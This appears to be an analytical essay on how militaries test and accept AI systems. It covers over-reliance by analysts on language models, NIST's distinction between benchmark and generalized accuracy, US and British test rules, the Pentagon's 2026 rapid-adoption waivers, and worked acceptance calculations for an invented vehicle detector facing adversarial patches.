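Suppose analysts working alone are right in 80% of cases and a model in 85%. When they work together, the analysts accept 95% of the model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If they reject a right answer, their own is wrong, and if they reject a wrong answer, they find the right one half the time. The team's accuracy is then

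0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.83

The analysts and the model together are more accurate than the analysts alone but less accurate than the model alone. In every 100 cases, the analysts correct just over two of the model's errors but change just over four of its right answers to wrong ones. The team's slightly lower accuracy is not enough reason for the force to remove the analysts, because the team may still make fewer of the errors that kill people. Testers therefore also need to compare the consequences of each group's errors.

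Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates may encourage operators to defer too much to a model. They cite results from HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions and invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94% of the time. These figures predate the models that the Pentagon adopted in 2026. They also measure only how often models are wrong, and measuring how often users believe and rely on the wrong answers requires a trial with people.

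A trial that compares analysts working alone with analysts using a language model needs enough wrong model answers to measure their effect. If the model is right 85% of the time, an analyst who works through 40 cases will see only about six errors. The tester can add more errors, but analysts who meet too many will become more suspicious than they would be in service. Using more cases and more analysts is safer. The tester should assign analysts to the two groups at random and give both groups the same cases.

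Trials also need realistic time pressure. One thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. With ten reviewers on duty at all times, each would have about 14 minutes per target. Kane and Chaudhry do not say how many people reviewed the targets in the Iran campaign, or for how long. A trial that gave analysts an hour per case would probably underestimate the rate of over-reliance at that pace.

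Other organisations have moved towards tests with people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon develop measures for human-AI teams and keep testing systems after it buys them. NIST's ARIA programme combines model tests and red-teaming with field tests by users, according to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

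### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If a model answers 80% of the questions in a planning benchmark correctly, its benchmark accuracy is 80%. A buyer usually wants to know the model's generalized accuracy on planning questions, which is harder to establish.

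The estimates of the two are often nearly the same, but their error bars differ. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. If a tester asks n questions and repeats each one K times, with independent answers, the variances of the estimates are approximately

benchmark accuracy: W ÷ (n × K)

generalized accuracy: B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × K)

W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which reflects how much answers to the same question vary. B is the variance of pᵢ across questions. Only generalized accuracy includes B, because a different selection of questions could have been easier or harder.

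For example, suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. The model always answers half of them correctly and has a 60% chance on each of the others, so its accuracy is 80%, W is 0.12 and B is 0.04. The 95% margins of error are:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| 10 | ±1.5 points | ±3.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.8 points |

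More runs can remove all the uncertainty about the model's score on this set of 200 questions, but only adding questions can reduce the uncertainty about how well the set represents other questions. A supplier who ran the benchmark many times could truthfully report 80% with a tiny margin of error, and a buyer might mistake that for the margin of error on new questions.

NIST researchers applied these methods to 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who chose the higher-scoring model of such a pair might gain nothing on new questions. The summary also explains that a common method, dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives error bars that are too wide for benchmark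 accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

The researchers also used generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model together. These gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their repeated answers to each question were more consistent for problems about simple tables than for those about logical fallacies. Separating the two kinds of variation would also help interpret repeated attacks, by showing whether a 2% success rate comes from a few weak points or from a small chance of success everywhere.

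Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, so a benchmark about supply by sea cannot be used to estimate a model's accuracy on questions about a land campaign. Neither measure shows how a model performs against an opponent who looks for the questions it answers worst. NIST leaves for further work the question of which methods can distinguish worst-case performance from average reliability.

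### Thirty days from release to adoption

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, but left the method to later guidance. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing rules not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June, NSPM-11, repeated the deadline.

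There is a reasonable case for approving new models quickly. If a new model makes half as many errors as the old one, every month of delay leaves staff with twice as many errors as necessary. By the time a slow approval process finishes, the company may also have replaced the version that was tested. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago. DIU wants Mystic Depot to assess new models as companies release them.

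Kane and Chaudhry argue that the capacity to evaluate models has not kept pace with their adoption. On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars but assigned it no office or funding. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste may defeat its own purpose, because operators will learn to avoid a model whose failures nobody has identified.

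Kane and Chaudhry give evidence of missing capacity but not of harm from early adoption, since they don't compare the errors of models the Pentagon adopted quickly with those of models it tested for longer. The evidence for fast adoption has a similar gap, because the number of targets a model generates in a day doesn't show how many were correct.

Whether 30 days is long enough depends largely on what is ready when a model comes out. At one attempt per minute, an automated harness could make the 2,800 attack attempts described above in about two days. The trial with analysts would take more preparation. To measure an over-reliance rate of about 70% to within ten points, a tester needs roughly 80 wrong answers, or about 540 cases if the model is right 85% of the time. At 20 minutes per case, ten analysts could finish in two or three working days, but the tester would need more analysts to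 allow for differences between people, plus a second group working without the model. Both tests fit within a month if the harness, the unseen cases and analysts with the right security clearance are already in place. If the Pentagon has to find them after each release, it will probably miss the deadline or skip part of the testing.

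## Turning scores into a decision to field a system

After testing, an official has to decide whether the scores are good enough to field the system. US and British rules list much of what testers must examine before that decision, but each programme sets its own required level of performance.

### Test requirements in the United States

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It took effect on 9 December 2024, the same day as its parent instruction, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The manual covers operational testing, which examines a system in realistic military use, and live fire testing, which examines how well it survives attack and how much damage it can do. Several requirements concern robustness:

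- Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. It must resemble real operations and include examples unlike the training data.
- They must evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including the people who use it, and examine the consequences of its errors.
- Live fire tests must include evasion, data poisoning and attempts to extract information from the model.
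- The test strategy must name metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how testers will derive others for the particular mission.

Live fire tests must include attacks, but an evaluation under attack is only one of the things that operational testing of the model itself "may include". A system that needs no live fire test may therefore reach a fielding decision without an evasion test.

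The manual sets no numerical threshold. Developers can retrain a model until it reaches the "required performance metrics", which each programme defines when it writes its requirements. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover the language models discussed in the previous section.

*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that US instructions and manuals set requirements, while guidebooks add detail. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is therefore advice, and no figure in it would bind a programme. It covers tests run while engineers are still building a system. It warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because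 small changes in input can alter their output, and that testers may be unable to generalise from particular tests. It recommends that testers join a project early, supplement physical tests with formal methods, and make sure every requirement is testable. The Department of Defense (2025) added a companion guidebook for autonomous systems in September. The page for the Department of War's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* lists the AI guidebook as available guidance.

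### What the 2026 waiver power changes

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, named test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fast adoption in its AI strategy of 9 January. Its Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive rules not set by law. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks".

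The main change is who can grant an exception. Under the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves exceptions for systems on the department's oversight list. A programme that wants to skip a test can now seek a waiver from the new board, whose purpose is to speed up adoption. The board belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also published the AI guidebook.

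The board can't waive tests that Congress requires. US law, for example, prevents a major weapon programme from moving beyond low-rate production before it completes operational testing. But many of the manual's detailed rules, such as those on independent test data, appear to be department policy, which the board could waive. The strategy doesn't cancel the manual, although it orders officials to align all AI policy guidance with the new priorities.

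The strategy justifies this by arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That may be true of an office tool whose mistakes staff can easily correct. For a weapon, it depends on how often the weapon fails and how serious each failure is, which a waived test would have measured. Approval no longer implies that a particular test took place, and the strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so a commander who receives a system should ask which tests the board waived.

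### Test requirements in Britain

British projects follow the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. Part 1 is a directive, which the ministry describes in a later report as its principal policy framework for AI. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version is due by November 2026.

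JSP 936 provides no "dependability scale". Each project must set performance targets for the conditions in which the system will operate, and show that the system meets them with confidence that matches the risk of failure. The officials who own that risk judge whether the evidence is adequate. Projects must also define how the system should respond to reasonably expected inputs outside its intended design, and show that it responds that way. Projects that buy a civilian robot or autonomous system must test how much its performance drops in military conditions.

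JSP 936 uses "robust" in a slightly different sense from most of the research. Under the directive, a robust system handles inputs outside its intended design and "responds appropriately", which need not mean giving the right answer. Suppose a detector receives an image unlike anything in its training data, reports that it can't classify the vehicle and alerts an operator. The directive could count that as robust behaviour, although an accuracy test would record an error. Before the test, the supplier and buyer should agree on how to count such responses.

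Projects can also tailor requirements they can't meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk. The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point" in its cover note. The Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook to support the directive, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

The level of approval a project needs depends on its ethical risk. A critical risk goes to the ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers, while the organisation running the project can handle a minor one. The rating measures the risk that remains when controls work as intended. A project can therefore lower its rating and avoid senior scrutiny by assuming that operators will catch most of a model's errors, even if nobody has tested whether they do. Officials should ask for evidence from such tests before they accept the lower rating.

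### Weighting damage by likelihood

A decision-maker with separate results for clear weather, haze and attack still needs a way to combine them. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, took one from statistical decision theory:

risk = Σ (likelihood of scenario × average damage in scenario)

The likelihoods add up to 1. To calculate the damage, the tester runs the model on inputs from each scenario and gives every output a damage score, which should reflect the harm an error does. For a self-driving car, failing to detect a pedestrian on the road is worse than failing to detect one away from it, though the number of wrong pixels may be the same. The average damage score in each scenario is a "key risk indicator", which shows where the model is weak.

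Because the method stores the result for each input separately, a user can change the likelihoods or add a scenario without repeating the earlier tests. This would help a force that moves from a dry region to a foggy one.

This measure also accounts for how likely a harmful change is, whereas robust accuracy treats any such change within the budget as if it always occurred. Schwerdtner and colleagues give the example of a car in a city with frequent fog and rain, where there is a 0.1% chance that someone has altered a street sign to fool the model. The attack adds little to the total risk unless the damage is very large.

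The paper tested the method on 20 image classifiers for CIFAR-10, using sensor faults, random noise, weather and attacks. It counted every changed answer as equally damaging and took a plain average of the indicators. If the four kinds of disturbance had equal weight, attacks made up 25% of the total, 250 times their share in the street sign example. One of the training methods made classifiers much more resistant to attacks but hardly changed their resistance to anything else, so the rank of those classifiers depends on the weight given to attacks. The published ranking therefore can't guide a choice for any particular use.

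### An acceptance decision for an invented detector

Suppose a force wants to buy a system that finds vehicles and decides whether each one is a military target. The force requires an average accuracy of at least 85%.

| Condition | Likelihood | Accuracy | Likelihood × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| Haze | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| Deliberate attack | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
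| All | 1.00 | | 0.875 |

The detector passes with an average of 87.5%. If every error does one unit of damage, the risk is 0.125 units per vehicle.

Now suppose the opponent attacks in half of all encounters, and the other two likelihoods shrink in proportion, to about 0.37 and 0.13. The average falls to about 56%, although the detector hasn't changed. For any share of attacks,

average accuracy = 0.911 − 0.711 × share of attacks

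The detector therefore fails the requirement once attacks make up more than about 8.5% of encounters.

### Why an opponent's likelihoods are different

The force can use years of weather records to estimate how often it will encounter haze, because its choice of detector doesn't affect how often haze occurs. But an opponent who learns that a detector is right only 20% of the time under attack has a reason to attack it more often. A low rate of past attacks may only mean that the opponent hadn't yet found the weakness, or that the old system wasn't worth attacking.

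The opponent also chooses when to attack. If it saves its attacks for the most important targets, 5% of encounters could account for most of the harm. An average that weights all encounters equally would understate that harm, even if the 5% figure were correct. The framework from Schwerdtner and colleagues accounts for part of the problem by letting hostile changes depend on the model under test, but it still needs a likelihood for those changes, which test data can't supply.

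The opponent's choices have limits, such as the size of patch that fits on a vehicle. Intelligence about the opponent's equipment and training can help set a range, but it doesn't justify a single figure such as 5%.

A buyer can often choose between systems without a precise estimate of how common attacks will be. Suppose a rival detector is right 90% of the time in clear weather, 75% in haze and 60% under attack. At the original likelihoods it averages 84.8%, so the first detector looks better and the rival narrowly fails the 85% requirement. But the rival has the higher average whenever attacks exceed about 11% of encounters, so the buyer only needs to judge whether attacks could plausibly become that common. If they could, the rival is the safer choice, and the force should reconsider the 85% requirement.

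### How many trials are enough

The accuracies in the table are estimates from a limited number of trials. If a system fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs enough trials to make this chance less than 5% when p is 1%:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05

The smallest number that works is 299. After 298 trials without a failure, the chance is still very slightly above 5%.

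This test can reject a good system. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the permitted rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A plan that allows one failure in 473 trials gives the buyer the same assurance, and the good system then passes 92% of the time. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because adding 174 trials only after seeing a failure would give a poor system a second chance to pass and weaken the assurance.

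The trials must also be independent. A detector's misses tend to cluster, so 300 frames from a ten-second video of one vehicle are closer to one trial than to 300.

Splitting 299 trials according to the likelihoods in the table leaves only about 15 that involve an attack. Fifteen trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate under attack is below about 18%. To show a rate below 1% in every condition, a force needs at least 299 trials in each.

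None of this gives assurance against a new attack, because the calculation assumes that the trials and future encounters are random samples from the same population. If all 299 trials used patches designed for a different detector, the results support a claim only about such patches. An opponent who captures the detector and designs a patch for it may succeed every time, and the trials would provide no evidence about that patch. More trials with the old patches would only make the estimated failure rate against those patches more precise.

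### From accuracy to missed targets and workload

Accuracy counts a missed target and an attack on a civilian vehicle as the same kind of error. To count them separately, suppose the force meets 1,000 vehicles, of which 400 are military targets and 600 are civilian. The detector misclassifies the same share of each group: 5% in clear weather, 20% in haze and 80% under attack.

At the original likelihoods, the detector misses 50 targets and labels 75 civilian vehicles as targets. A force that fired at everything labelled as a target would attack all 75, which the average accuracy of 87.5% does not show.

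The force can reduce the harm in two ways. First, an operator can check every vehicle that the detector labels as a target. Suppose each check takes a minute, and the operator catches 92% of the false labels but wrongly rejects 4% of the true ones. Second, the force can use a fallback, in which a warning system looks for signs of an attack and passes suspicious images to an analyst, who examines the scene without using the detector's labels. Suppose the warning system flags 90% of attacked images and 10% of the rest, and the analyst takes three minutes per vehicle, misses 10% of targets and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for targets.

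The last row of the table shows the existing method, in which analysts examine all 1,000 vehicles in this way. Patches designed for the detector don't affect the analysts.

| Arrangement | Share of attacks | Missed targets | Civilian vehicles attacked | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 5% | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| | 50% | 178 | 267 | 0 |
| Detector and operator check | 5% | 64 | 6 | 7 |
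| | 50% | 187 | 21 | 8 |
| Detector, check and fallback | 5% | 50 | 6 | 13 |
| | 50% | 59 | 10 | 29 |
| Analysts alone | Any | 40 | 12 | 50 |

Suppose the force decided before the test that it could accept at most 70 missed targets, 10 attacks on civilian vehicles and 30 hours of work. The detector alone fails whether the share of attacks is 5% or 50%. With an operator check, it passes at 5% but fails at 50%, because the operator never sees the targets that the detector missed. With both the operator check and the fallback, it passes at both shares. The analysts miss the fewest targets, but they need too many hours and attack slightly too many civilian vehicles, since nobody checks their decisions.

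The official would therefore approve the detector only on the condition that both safeguards are used. An attack would then mainly add to the analysts' workload. At 50%, the work more than doubles, from 13 hours to 29, so an opponent might attack just to exhaust the analysts. Planners need to know how many analysts are on duty and what happens when they fall behind.

The safeguards also need testing. If the opponent learns to avoid the warning system, so that it flags only 20% of attacked images, the full arrangement fails badly, missing 158 targets and hitting 19 civilian vehicles when half of the encounters are attacks. The figures for the operator may also be too optimistic, because someone used to a reliable detector may check less carefully, and the share of false labels rises from 18% to 55% at that rate of attack. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate whether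 users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, so the test should include attacks that the operators don't expect.

### Tests for a meaningful metric

The example suggests six tests of whether a metric can support a fielding decision. The metric should be defined for a stated threat, relate to an effect on the mission, have a known uncertainty, be hard to game, allow comparison with the existing system, and have a threshold that officials set beforehand.

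An accuracy of 20% "under attack" means little unless the report describes the attack. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, recommends choosing attacks according to the threat model and the attacker's access. The final report should also list what the testers couldn't assess and the risk this creates. For example, they might lack the training data, which the researchers consider critical for assessing a model's performance. A buyer can then tell whether a system withstood a kind of attack or was never tested against it.

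The tester has to measure the complete system to connect a score to the mission. The Sandia researchers recommend checking that the model performs as well inside the system as it does by itself, and reporting results separately for groups that matter to its use. In the example, the tester would report separate error rates for military and civilian vehicles. If all the errors in clear weather involved civilian vehicles, accuracy would still be 95%, but the detector would mislabel 35 civilian vehicles in those conditions instead of 21.

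Testers can calculate only part of the uncertainty in a score. If the accuracy of 20% under attack came from eight correct answers in 40 trials, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 35%. That interval covers chance variation in the tests but not the possibility of a better attack. A report should describe that risk in words instead of widening the interval by an arbitrary amount.

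Weighted averages are easy to game. In the acceptance example, a supplier who raises accuracy in clear weather from 95% to 97% adds 1.4 points to the average. To gain as much from accuracy under attack, the supplier would have to raise it from 20% to 48%. The supplier will probably choose the cheaper option, which is likely to be more training on clear images. Setting a minimum score for each condition prevents this. Keeping the test data secret, as the manual requires, does not, because the supplier needs to know only the weights.

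The 2026 strategy has a similar weakness. It requires metrics for deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and bases later funding mainly on the last two. Usage rises when commanders order staff to use a tool, whether or not the tool is robust. Mission impact is more informative, but it provides little evidence of how the tool performs under attack if no opponent has attacked it yet.

A comparison with the existing system shows whether the new one is worth having. JSP 936 requires a project that replaces or supplements an existing approach to consider whether that approach's performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the project may aim for performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent". This standard can mislead if officials apply it to average accuracy. Suppose the existing method is right 87% of the time in every condition, including under attack. The invented detector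 averages 87.5%, so it is globally equivalent, but its accuracy under attack is 67 points lower. The project should compare the two systems in each condition and explain any loss.

Officials need to fix the threshold before they see the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent years on a detector may decide that 87.5% is close enough to the 90% it had in mind. Choosing the metric afterwards is just as harmful. If an inadequate system has a 10% chance of passing on each of ten independent metrics, it has a 65% chance of passing on at least one, which its supporters can then present as the important one. Officials should also specify how to treat uncertainty, for instance by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the threshold. They can change the threshold if the mission changes, but they should record the reason and apply the new threshold to every candidate.

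An acceptance decision applies only to the version and conditions tested. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models change so often that testing once and deploying indefinitely no longer works. Narrower systems also change when they receive new sensors or data. The manual requires a monitoring plan that identifies changes that may need further testing. For the invented detector, these changes should include the discovery of a patch that the tests didn't cover, even if the detector's software stays the same.

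### The case for and against one overall score

Procurement officers may object to a table of separate measures because they have to choose one bid, often from many, and explain the choice to the losing bidders. A single score treats all bidders alike and is easy to audit. With a dozen measures, an officer who favours one supplier can stress those on which it does well. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related case for benchmarks, which it expects to improve procurement efficiency by screening out underperforming systems. It doesn't argue for one overall score, but a score would serve that purpose.

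Officers do need a fixed rule, but a weighted average is a poor one for this decision because good results in easy conditions can offset failure in a dangerous one. It also moves the favouritism into the choice of weights, where it is harder to see.

The choice between the detector with its safeguards and analysts alone depends heavily on how the errors are weighted. Suppose a strike on a civilian vehicle counts as five times as bad as a missed target, and the score leaves out working hours. Lower scores are better. The detector with its safeguards scores 78 when attacks make up 5% of encounters and 108 when they make up 50%, while the analysts score 100 in both cases. If the two errors count equally, the analysts score better at both attack rates. Testing the detector cannot settle how many missed targets are as bad as one strike on a civilian vehicle. A commander or minister has to make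 that judgement openly, because readers cannot see it in a single score.

Officers can keep most of the convenience of a single score by setting a minimum for each condition and using the score only to rank bids that meet every minimum. The rule is still fixed, public and the same for everyone. With minimums of 85% in clear weather, 70% in haze and 50% under attack, the first hypothetical detector fails and the second passes, although the first has the higher average.

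Minimums can rule out a good system over a small shortfall. A detector that scores 49% under attack would fail a 50% minimum even if it were far better than its rivals in every other condition, and the one-point difference could be due to chance. The test plan can allow for this by requiring more trials of any system whose confidence interval includes the minimum. A single score may be enough for early screening of many candidates, provided that the officers test the remaining ones in each condition before buying one.
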